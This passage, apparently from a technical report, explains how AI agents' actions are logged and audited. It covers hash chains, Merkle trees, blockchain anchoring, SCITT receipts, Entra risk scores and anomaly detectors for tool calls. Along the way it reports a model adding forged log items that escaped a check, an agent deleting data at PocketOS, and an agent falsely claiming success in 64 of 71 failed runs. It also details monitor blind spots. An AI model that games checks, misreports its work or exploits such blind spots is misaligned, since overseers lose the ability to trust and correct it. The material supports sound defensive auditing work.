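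A language model that knew the rules then tried to add false items that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught every item with newly written text but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. It had checked only whether each sentence had a match, so two copies could match the same original. The researchers fixed this by allowing each original to match only once. The insurance company should likewise allow each delivered email to match only one log entry. Otherwise, two entries for the same recipient and attachment could both match a single delivery.

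The source of the second record also matters. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failed software test to "passed" before it reached either the model or the agent's log, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result. Only the record of programs revealed the change, because the test program had reported a failure when it ended. It did so in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. The equivalent for an email is the gateway's record of what it delivered.

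### What an independent record can't cover

A mail gateway records only emails that pass through it. If the firm's agent can also upload a file to a website or use a private email account, it can send a document out without creating an entry at the gateway. The agent's log and the gateway's log could match even though both omit the upload.

The remedy is to close the other routes, as Dai and colleagues did by running their agents in a closed network whose only exit was the program that kept the second record. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A company can do something similar by blocking an agent's direct internet access and making every request pass through a gateway. It should then try to bypass the gateway, because the claim that every email passes through it also needs evidence. This is easier for an agent with three tools than for one that can write and run its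 own programs.

A log kept independently of the agent may still be under the firm's control. In Zhao's example, the firm's own staff run the mail gateway and export its log. That protects against a faulty agent, but a firm that wanted to hide an email could edit both logs. Dai and colleagues checked for such changes by comparing their second record with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched. Logs from a recipient's mail server could provide the same check for emails, but the firm usually can't make the recipient share them.

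Even a complete set of records doesn't show what the approver understood. The grant for tx-19 contains the attachment's hash, which no person can read. Alvarez presumably looked at a file name or a preview, and the grant doesn't record whether Alvarez opened the document or noticed a confidential paragraph on page 12. The firm could log what the approval page displayed and for how long. An approval two seconds after the page opened would suggest that Alvarez didn't read a 40-page attachment, but ten minutes on the page wouldn't prove that Alvarez did.

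Because frequent requests encourage careless approval, Zhao recommends approving a limited batch of actions together. The approver then makes fewer and perhaps more careful decisions, but each mistake affects more documents. Either way, the records can show that someone signed in as Alvarez approved a particular file for a particular recipient before the agent sent it, but not that Alvarez reviewed the file, so the firm shouldn't claim that.

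## The Agent Flight Recorder: making later changes to the record detectable

In Shaw's crash tests, hash chains passed verification even though their newest entries were missing. An intruder can also falsify a complete record later to hide a break-in, or a company can do so to win a dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts.

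*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research system that makes later changes to an agent's record detectable, even if the agent's own operator makes them. The system records the agent's actions, links the entries with hashes and regularly publishes a 32-byte summary on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. Completeness is explicitly not a goal, so some actions may never be recorded.

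### Eight fields for each action

The recorder intercepts tool calls and stores eight fields for each. The table shows their values for the repair offer that claims-helper passed to letter-writer in run 33.

| Field | Content | Entry for the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | `send_email`, customer's address, text of the offer |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their version and verdict | Email rules, version 5; a person must approve |
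| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the approver saw | L. Brandt, 11:03:40, text of the offer |
| Execution | The exact command or request that ran | Request to the mail gateway |
| Effects | What changed or came back | Gateway accepted the email |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results the agent used, with hashes, and the environment | Claim file 4517, garage's estimate; production |
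| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, its tools and add-ons | Letter-writer and its email tool |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that passed on the task, its log entry and the authority it gave | Claims-helper, hand-off entry, may send this offer |

Intent and execution are separate fields because software between the model and the gateway can change a request. If the two fields contain different recipients, the model did not choose the address that received the email. The context field helps with prompt injection, where the harmful instruction may come from a document the agent read many steps earlier.

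A name in the approval field is weak evidence of approval, since any program can write "L. Brandt" there. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the particular action. They leave the model's written reasoning out of the record because its form varies between providers, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

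An entry that includes an action's effects can't be finished until the action is over. If the computer crashes after the gateway accepts an email but before the recorder saves the entry, the log presumably has no record of the email. Sharif's format avoids this for high-risk systems by requiring a record before the action.

### A chain of four events

Two programs might write the same event with its fields in different orders and get different hashes, even though nobody has changed the event. The recorder therefore uses a strict form of CBOR, a compact data format, that fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

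It then splits each event into a payload and a record. The payload contains the eight fields and can be encrypted. The record is short and contains the event's number, time and tool name, a hash of the payload and a hash of the previous record. Only the records form the chain, so a verifier can check it without reading anything confidential.

Suppose claims-helper logs four events. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters:

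| Record | Payload | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file 4471 | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | Email summary to j.lind@example.com | a31f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Add note to the claim | 7c09 | e5d2 |
| 4 | Close the claim | e5d2 | 18b6 |

j.lind turns out to be a stranger, and somebody at the company changes the recipient in event 2 to the customer's address. The payload no longer matches the payload hash in record 2, so that check fails. The forger can put a new payload hash into record 2, but this changes the record's own hash, say to 4f90. Record 3 still contains the old hash, 7c09, so the link between records 2 and 3 fails.

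A forger can write 4f90 into record 3 and then correct record 4 in the same way. Every link then passes, because computing a hash requires no secret. The only remaining sign is that the last record's hash is no longer 18b6. A verifier will notice this only if someone has kept the original value where the forger can't alter it.

Any log that is only a hash chain has this weakness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package that writes an agent's actions to such a log, and notes that anyone can check the log without a key. But anyone who can edit the file can also recompute the chain without one. A customer who receives the file from a supplier should therefore ask who else has a copy of its last hash.

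*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to prevent an intruder from rebuilding the chain. The logging computer starts with a secret that it shares with a trusted machine and uses it to authenticate the first entry. After each entry, the computer replaces the current secret with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 4 finds only the secret for entry 5. Hashes can't be reversed, so the intruder can't work out the secret needed to forge a valid replacement for entry 2.

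That protects a company from intruders, but it doesn't protect customers from the company, which could have kept a copy of the first secret. The Flight Recorder addresses this by publishing a value that commits the company to the whole log.

### Why a proof for one event in 100 needs seven hashes

Publishing a hash after every action would be expensive. The recorder instead collects events in batches, called epochs, and combines the hashes of their records in a Merkle tree. For the four events above, the tree looks like this:

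```
             M = H(A || B)
            /             \
   A = H(h1 || h2)   B = H(h3 || h4)
      /      \          /      \
     h1      h2        h3      h4
```

Here h1 to h4 are the hashes of the four records, H is the hash function and || joins two values. The hash at the top, M, is the Merkle root.

To prove that record 2 belongs to the batch, the company gives the verifier the record, h1 and B. The verifier hashes the record to get h2, combines it with h1 to get A, and combines A with B to get M. If the company has altered the record, the result will differ from the original root. The verifier does not need the other records or their payloads.

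The proof contains one hash for each level the verifier climbs, and each level has about half as many values as the one below. With 100 events, the number of values falls from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. That takes seven steps, so the proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes. A batch of 1,000 events would need ten hashes.

The tree's advantage over a hash chain grows with the size of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event is in the log could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree. An auditor can also use the tree to verify that today's log still contains everything in last week's version, without checking every entry.

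The Flight Recorder links its batches as well. It combines the Merkle root of epoch t, written M_t, with the published value for the epoch before:

```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

Each epoch root R_t is computed from M_t and the previous root, R_(t-1), so it depends on every earlier batch. The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous root. If the company removes epoch 12 and presents epoch 13 as the successor of epoch 11, the calculation for epoch 13 gives the wrong root. A verifier who has computed M_t also needs R_(t-1) to compute R_t, but R_(t-1) is already public.

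### Publishing the root

At the end of each epoch, the recorder sends the root R_t to a contract, a small program that runs on the blockchain. The contract stores the root, a pointer to the previous root, the sender's address, the epoch's number and the time. It receives nothing about what the agent did. Publishing a hash in this way is called anchoring.

Anchoring exposes a forger who rewrites all four records, because the new root doesn't match the original on the blockchain. It also exposes a company that shows each of two business partners a different version of its log. Both versions pass their internal checks, but at most one matches the published root.

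The partners must know which contract and sender address belong to the company. Otherwise, the company could publish each version from a separate address. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the company identify both the contract and the address in a signed document. If one sender publishes two roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

Brömme explains that an anchor proves only that a record existed by the published time, which can be well after the event. In run 33, Brandt approved the offer four seconds before letter-writer sent it, so both events would probably share an epoch and an anchor. An auditor then couldn't tell from the anchor which came first and would have to rely on the recorder's numbering. Brömme recommends anchoring high-impact events such as approvals individually and routine ones in batches. For an irreversible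 payment, the company could also wait for the approval's anchor before it pays.

An intruder can rewrite an epoch's events until its root is public. At one event per second and 100 events per epoch, this window is 100 seconds. An insurance company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, evenly spread, would fill an epoch in about 14 minutes. With fixed batches of 100, anyone watching the contract could also estimate how busy the company's agents are. Publishing a root every minute, whatever the number of events, would shorten the window and hide the count.

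### Speed and cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on synthetic data from a generator that imitated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, about 15% of them in parallel. They ran five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. The table shows the results for 10,000 events. The slowest 1% of events took at least the time in the fourth column.

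| Configuration | New layer | Median time per event | Slowest 1% | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain log in JSON, a common text format | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Schema | Eight fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | Batches of 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | Signed transaction for the blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

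The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to what a plain log takes, which is negligible for an agent. The paper's summary says it adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those totals include the plain log's 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Every hundredth event takes much longer because the recorder has to build a tree and sign a transaction. The test didn't include sending that transaction, which a real system would do in the background.

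The researchers also replayed five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The runs contain only 38 events in total, and none is an approval or a delegation, so they support the claim that recording is fast but don't test the fields that matter most in a dispute.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test blockchain, measured the computation each required and multiplied it by assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network (a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain) and $6,885 on Ethereum. Batches of ten would cut the window to ten seconds and raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95. At these prices, the insurance company could publish a root every minute for about $3.30 a day. Fees fluctuate, but most companies could afford even a tenfold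 increase.

### Simulated tampering

The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events, trying each kind of attack at ten positions. There were no false alarms. The table shows how often each configuration detected the attack.

| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
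| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log (fork) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, because no later event contains its hash. The 90% detection rate therefore assumes that the attacker doesn't recompute all the later links, which would have evaded the chain every time. The Merkle result similarly assumes that the attacker can't replace the stored tree. A thorough rewrite of the record amounts to a fork, and only anchoring detected forks, so the last row is the best guide to how the system would perform against a dishonest operator.

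The log's length also helped, because 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so even the last event belonged to a finished batch. A live log usually ends in an unfinished batch, and an intruder could delete the events in it without contradicting any published root. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this requires a copy of the log on another computer.

The last experiment compared searching by field with a text search of the plain log, using synthetic logs with planted failures. A text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant (a precision of 0.013). A text search for delegations returned 13, again with one relevant (0.077). Searching by field returned only the relevant entry in both cases.

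The comparison gives the structured log an advantage, because the field search used the exact rule name, `destructive_command_check`, while the text search looked for any mention of a policy check or guardrail. Searching the text for the rule's name might have worked just as well, if the plain log contained it. A query for the whole chain of events behind a harmful action is better evidence for structured fields. Text search couldn't reconstruct that chain because the plain log had no links between events. These results don't depend on cryptography, since the configuration with fields but no hash chain already got perfect results.

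The synthetic tests don't show how the recorder performs when keys are stolen, the blockchain is congested or an attacker has studied the system. The researchers devised the attacks and queries themselves, and ran each of these two experiments only once. They also didn't compare the system with simpler ways of timestamping a record, so the results can't show that a company needs a blockchain.

### Simpler ways to fix a record in time

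| Method | How it works | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage refuses to change or delete entries | Whoever runs the storage |
| Signed digest | A service regularly signs hashes of the log | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs a hash together with the time | The authority |
| Transparency log | An outside service adds signed statements to a log that others can check | The service, and whoever checks it |
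| Public blockchain | Many computers keep the same list of hashes | That the blockchain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it |

Write-once storage is the only method here designed to prevent deletion. The others can reveal a deletion but can't restore what was deleted. Schneier and Kelsey made this point in 1998, when the options included writable CDs and paper printouts. They also noted that a company with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, because it can send every entry there immediately. Most companies have such a connection today.

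Amazon's cloud service AWS offers signed digests for CloudTrail, its log of activity in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest lists the log files from the past hour with their hashes and includes the signature of the previous digest. A customer can use the digests to show that its own staff haven't changed the logs. They would be less useful in a dispute with AWS, which produces both the logs and the digests.

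A timestamping authority receives only a hash of the log, so the company can keep the log itself private. Timestamping works well if both sides in a dispute accept the authority, and ideally they agree on one before the dispute begins.

Transparency logs add public scrutiny. In June 2026 the IETF published a general standard for them, called SCITT. Under SCITT, a company signs a statement, and an outside service checks that it meets a stated policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare this process to notarisation. The standard's main use is for statements about software, such as lists of components or test results.

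Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts it to agents. The operator signs a record of every action that moves money, changes a contract, touches regulated data, seriously affects a person or is hard to undo. It has to submit the record to an independent custodian within 300 seconds of capturing it. A verifier then makes four checks:

1. The content matches its hash.
2. The chain hash matches the content's hash, the previous chain hash, the time and the agent's identifier.
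3. The operator's signature is valid.
4. The record's number is one higher than the previous record's.

Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers would reveal suppressed records even if an attacker controlled the recording software. This is too optimistic, because software that discards an action before numbering it leaves no gap. Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian can falsify records if they collude. The draft is an individual proposal from VERIDIC, the company that publishes the record format the draft uses, and this first version expired in October 2026.

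According to a newer proposal, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a receipt proves only that a statement is in the log as the service presented it. A dishonest service could still show someone else a different version, and people would have to compare versions to discover this. Emirdag treats protection against this as a guarantee of the SCITT architecture, but Toraman's reading seems right, because one receipt can't show what the service presented to others. Toraman also reports that nobody has yet published a reproducible demonstration of registering these agent receipts with an outside service.

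Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper for two organisations that have already agreed on an auditor. They consider a blockchain justified when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. Even then, the parties must establish in advance which sender address is authentic and where to get the payloads.

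The insurance company mainly worries that an agent, an intruder or an employee might alter its log. It could address this by copying every entry to write-once storage that none of them controls. For disputes with the garage, the company could email the garage its latest root every evening. Schneier and Kelsey describe a similar arrangement in which computers store each other's latest hashes. The garage would then hold the value that exposes a later rewrite, and neither company would need a blockchain. A blockchain becomes more attractive if the insurance company's agents deal with hundreds of firms it hardly knows.

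### Showing an auditor three events out of a thousand

An auditor who investigates one customer's complaint shouldn't have to see other customers' data. The Flight Recorder therefore encrypts each payload with its own key. It derives these keys in two steps from a master secret, using HKDF, a standard one-way function for producing keys:

```
Epoch key:  K_t     = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)
Event key:  k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)
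```

If three events out of a thousand are relevant, the company gives the auditor three event keys. The auditor decrypts those payloads, checks each against the hash in its record, and checks the records against the published roots. The auditor can't use these keys to work out the epoch key or the key of any other event.

This selective disclosure works only if the auditor accepts event keys. Anyone who obtains an epoch key, for example through a court order, can derive all the event keys for that epoch and read 100 payloads instead of one. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future versions could use zero-knowledge proofs to let the company prove that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event.

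The same derivation makes deletion harder. If a customer asks the company to erase one event, destroying its event key is not enough, because the company can derive that key again from the epoch key. The company has to destroy the epoch key too, and if it wants to keep the other 99 payloads, it must re-encrypt them first.

Schneier and Kelsey's design already encrypted each entry with a separate key. Each key also depends on the entry's type, so the trusted machine can let an auditor read approvals but not customer files, for example. The auditor can't use these encryption keys to alter the log because they are separate from the secrets that authenticate entries.

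A company can also refuse to cooperate. The blockchain holds neither payloads nor keys, so if the company loses them, deliberately or otherwise, the root proves that a log existed but not who received an email. A business partner who expects disputes should therefore ask for an encrypted copy of the payloads and have the company deposit the master secret with a third party, because the copy is useless if the only key is lost.

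### False entries and compromised computers

The recorder can't verify that an entry was true when it was recorded, so a false entry passes every check, as the falsified aider logs did. Brömme notes that a compromised recording system could hide a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. An investigator needs the mail gateway's log to discover such a substitution, or an email that bypassed the recorder.

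Logs also can't guarantee the accuracy of entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer that writes them. Schneier and Kelsey considered this limit unavoidable, since the attacker then controls what the computer writes. Anchoring preserves the entries from before the takeover, but the blockchain doesn't show when the takeover happened, so the investigator has to establish the date from other evidence, such as login records. If an intruder was inside for three weeks before anyone noticed, the entries from those three weeks are suspect even if they were properly anchored.

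Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway for tool calls in a protected part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off recording or replace the recorder unnoticed. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that stolen keys and actions outside the protected area would remain risks.

All these protections also depend on somebody running the checks. Crosby and Wallach warn that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and that a dishonest log-keeper can safely alter entries they know will escape an audit. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators deposit money on the blockchain for anyone who proves tampering to claim. A company can start with an automatic daily check, run by people who do not administer the recorder. Brömme recommends anchoring the results of such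 checks too, so the company can later show when it last found its records intact.

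## Microsoft Entra ID Protection: scoring an agent's behaviour

The insurance company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. Published hashes can show that nobody has altered the record of those actions, but someone still has to find the few dangerous ones. Nobody can read that many entries, so companies use behavioural risk scores to decide where to look first.

Microsoft offers such a score in Entra, its service for managing identities and sign-ins. Entra's ID Protection feature estimates whether an account has been compromised, and it also covers agents that have their own Entra identity. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily comparison of old and new documentation, shows that Microsoft removed the "Preview" label from the version for agents on 17 June 2026.

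### Six signals and three levels

ID Protection works out what is normal for an agent and then looks for departures from it. Before the June revision, Microsoft listed six detections:

| Detection | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent requests something it doesn't usually use |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it has no permission for |
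| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user whose own account looks compromised |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known attack pattern |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator has decided that the agent is compromised |

Only the first two clearly depend on the agent's own past. All six were offline detections, meaning Entra made them after the sign-in. Offline results can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, according to Microsoft's general guide to risk detections, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Microsoft's log format for agents' risk events also has values for real-time and near-real-time detections, so the format allows for faster ones.

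The signals mostly concern sign-ins and access, not what an agent does with its access. If claims-helper sends a customer's summary to a stranger through the usual mail gateway at the usual time, probably none of the six will fire. A second Microsoft product, the data protection service Purview, covers activity more closely. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* announces that Purview can detect risky activities by agents on platforms such as Copilot Studio.

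ID Protection gives each agent a risk level of low, medium or high. Microsoft defines agent risk as the likelihood that an agent is compromised. Its more detailed definitions of the levels are for user accounts, where high means that Microsoft is highly confident of a compromise, medium means moderately severe anomalies and less confidence, and low means anomalies that are even weaker evidence. The level therefore doesn't measure how much damage the agent could do. An agent that makes a mistake while working for its owner, like the one at PocketOS, isn't compromised in this sense.

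Machine learning produces the levels. Microsoft's documentation doesn't give a formula for them, the weight of each signal, the length of the history behind the baseline, the boundary between medium and high, or the error rates. Customers therefore can't recompute a level or check whether "high" meant the same in March as in September. Publishing the boundaries could help an attacker stay just below "high", but that risk doesn't apply to error rates, which would help customers decide how much to trust an alert.

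When an agent uses a user's permissions, Entra attributes risky activity to the user instead of the agent, according to the revised text in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*. If claims-helper behaves oddly while working for M. Okafor, Entra flags Okafor. This makes sense if somebody has stolen Okafor's session, because the company can deal with that session without stopping the agent for everyone else. The rule works less well if the cause is a malicious instruction in a customer's document. Five employees who open the document through claims-helper could each get a flag while the agent gets none.

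### What an administrator or an automatic rule can do

An administrator who opens the report on risky agents has four main options:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Confirm compromise | Sets the level to high and triggers any rule that blocks high-risk agents |
| Confirm safe | Clears the risk and tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity |
| Dismiss | Clears the risk, but Entra continues to flag similar activity |
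| Disable | Stops all the agent's sign-ins to Entra and connected apps |

The choice between dismissing a risk and selecting "confirm safe" affects later alerts. Microsoft recommends dismissal for sign-ins that are unusual but harmless, such as those from a planned security test. Someone who picks "confirm safe" just to get an agent running again may prevent the next alert about a real attack.

Rules can also act automatically through Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token. Microsoft provides a template that blocks every agent with a high risk level, and advises starting it in report-only mode, which shows what the rule would have blocked. According to Microsoft's security guidance, Entra allows agents' token requests by default, so a flagged agent would keep operating as before unless a rule blocked it.

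According to Microsoft, Entra checks the rules when it issues or refreshes a token, although some services can react sooner to certain events. Even with a blocking rule, an agent may therefore keep working until its current token expires, as claims-helper did for a short time after the revocation in run 32. An agent that uses an API key avoids the check. Entra would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent's token came from Railway.

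### From Denning's profiles to Polyclaw's patterns

The idea behind ID Protection is much older than language models. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed a system that keeps a profile of each user's normal behaviour. It compares every new audit record with the matching profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile. Denning hypothesised that people who break into a system use it abnormally.

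A profile can be as simple as an average and a measure of spread. Suppose claims-helper signs in 40 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 70 sign-ins is six standard deviations above the average, so the system reports it. Entra's sign-in spike detection follows the same principle, though Microsoft doesn't say which statistic it uses.

The alternative is a fixed list of suspicious patterns, which the open-source agent Polyclaw uses. Polyclaw's *Tool Activity* describes how the software scores every tool call from 0 to 100 by comparing the call's arguments and result with known patterns. Each call also gets a severity level from low to critical. Polyclaw stores the matched patterns with the score so that a reader can see what raised it, but the score does not block anything by itself.

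| | Fixed patterns | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a history | No | Yes |
| New kind of attack | Missed unless it resembles an old one | Flagged if it looks unusual |
| Same call next month | Same score, if the patterns haven't changed | May get a different score |
| Explanation | The patterns that matched | The distance from normal, which may be hard to put into words |

Learned baselines have a mixed record in security. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, considered anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before, but reported that human-written lists of known threats had historically worked better than automatic anomaly flags. A company should start with a few fixed rules for its agents' most dangerous actions and use a baseline to look for other threats.

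### Ten bits of surprise

Denning's model also allowed for profiles of sequences, in which an event is abnormal if it rarely follows the event before it. Such profiles suit agents well, because an execution timeline already contains their tool calls in order.

To build such a profile, a company counts how often each tool call follows each other one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, adds one to every count so that a step nobody has seen before gets a small probability instead of zero. Suppose claims-helper has eight tools and a run can also end in success or failure, which makes ten possible next events. If a step has happened c times in 90 earlier cases, its estimated probability is:

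```
p = (c + 1) / (90 + 10)
```

The surprise of a step, measured in bits, is −log₂ p. A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and every further halving adds another bit. Here is the score for three steps in one run:

| Step | Earlier cases, out of 90 | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read claim file, then get repair estimate | 49 | 0.5 | 1.0 bits |
| Get repair estimate, then send email | 19 | 0.2 | 2.3 bits |
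| Send email, then export customer list | 0 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| All three | | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

Adding the bits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a ten-bit sequence has a probability of about one in a thousand. The last step contributes two thirds of the total, so it would be a good place for an investigator to start.

But a surprising step can be harmless. The last step would also have scored ten bits if it had been the first use of a new tool that looks up postal addresses. Good behaviour can also be rare. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) analysed 347 task sequences from an agent system called DunCrew. The agent followed an action with another action 68% of the time and with a check of its work 2.1% of the time. Checking would therefore score 5.6 bits, and carrying out another action would score 0.6.

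A harmful action can also be usual for an agent. If claims-helper has emailed a stranger instead of the customer every day for a year, that mistake is part of its baseline.

Long runs can also score high because surprise adds up across steps. A hundred ordinary steps, each with a probability of one half, score 100 bits, ten times the score of the run with the export. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length but can hide one bad step among many normal ones. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reported this problem with a related method that averaged numerical descriptions of an agent's steps. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, stayed below 0.70 out of 1. Comparing the whole run with the user's task raised it to about 0.82, but the method performed poorly on runs in other formats. For the score above, storing both the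 average and the most surprising step would be sensible.

The score is also based only on pairs of consecutive calls. An agent could read a confidential file, shorten it and email the result using only common pairs, even if it had never emailed a confidential file before. A profile based on three consecutive calls would reveal this, but it requires far more data because there are many more probabilities to estimate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the two kinds of profile using a standard statistical test that penalises the extra probabilities.

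### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It finds nine of the harmful runs but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the runs it flags are harmful.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the security team spends about 168 hours finding nine harmful runs. People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss the next alarm too quickly. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 11,000.

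A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both had the same error rates and their errors were fully independent, requiring both to flag a run would catch eight harmful runs and leave only ten false alarms. But two anomaly detectors tend to flag the same unusual but harmless runs, so a more specific second check is better. For emails, the company could compare the recipient with the address in the claim file, which has little to do with whether the sequence of calls was unusual.

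### What studies of agents' tool calls have found

Most studies test detectors on recorded runs and report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not account for how rare bad runs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce a thousand false alarms.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much information about each tool call a detector needs. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. A neural network given the tools' names, the length of their responses and a hash of the arguments reached an AUROC of only 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, it reached 0.92. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines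 many decision trees, reached 0.975, detecting 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagging 7.1% of the harmless ones.

Zavrak's detector depended on the arguments and results that OpenTelemetry omits by default, so a company that wants this kind of detection has to let the detector read customers' data. To reduce the privacy risk, the company could delete the text after scoring and keep only the score and the reasons for it.

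Even with the text, the network found just 37% of the attacks in one test when the attacker had changed only a tool's input, such as a file path or an email's recipient. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has 999 shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best method had an AUROC of 0.78. It found 61% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless sessions.

Zavrak also shows that a careless test can make a weak detector look good. When sessions from the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the AUROC without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had learned which tools went with which task. The RAS-Eval results still have another weakness, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's style.

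Older results vary widely. Zavrak cites TraceAegis, a 2025 system that achieved an F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector, trained on 35,000 artificial OpenTelemetry traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

#### Crude methods that work nearly as well

A detector is only useful if it beats simpler methods. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 72 methods, some deliberately crude, on evidence from before, during and after a run.

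The task before a run was to find permissions that an agent didn't need in 1,187 configurations from six sources. Flagging every permission gave an F1 of 0.60. A scanner with fixed rules reached 0.65 and a language model about 0.70. In one source, the permission the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest found all 510 unneeded ones without a mistake. A method that did well on this source might have learned only this ordering.

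Zhao and colleagues tested whether a method could tell failed runs from successful ones, both during a run and after it finished. Their data included 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym and 660 runs from tau-bench, which tests agents that deal with users. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter. A quarter of the way through each coding run, a flexible model that used only the run's size reached an AUROC of 0.79, although a live monitor couldn't know when a quarter of the run was over. For finished coding runs, adding information about how the steps depended on each other raised the AUROC of a simple size-based model by 0.147 but didn't improve a flexible one. On tau-bench, no method reached 0.70 at any stage.

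*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its failed runs were 2.4 times as long as its successful ones. The number of tokens the agent wrote predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80, and a combination of eight signals reached 0.83, which wasn't a significant improvement. A rule that treats long runs as suspicious would therefore suit this agent, but in SWE-Gym's coding runs it would tend to flag the successful ones.

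CURA was more useful for raising an alarm while the agent was still working. At each step it combines six signals, including phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning and unexpected changes on the screen, into one number. It adds this number to a running total and subtracts 0.5, but never lets the total fall below zero. The total soon falls again after one odd step, but several in a row raise it enough to set off the alarm. For example, step scores of 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 0.1 would give totals of 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 2.1.

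Kumar and colleagues set the alarm's threshold using only successful runs, so that they could be 95% confident it would go off in at most 10% of such runs. The alarm caught 42.3% of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. In a comparison at the same 10% limit, it caught 41% of failures, while an alarm based on token counts caught 34%. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, so its own reports could not replace the alarm.

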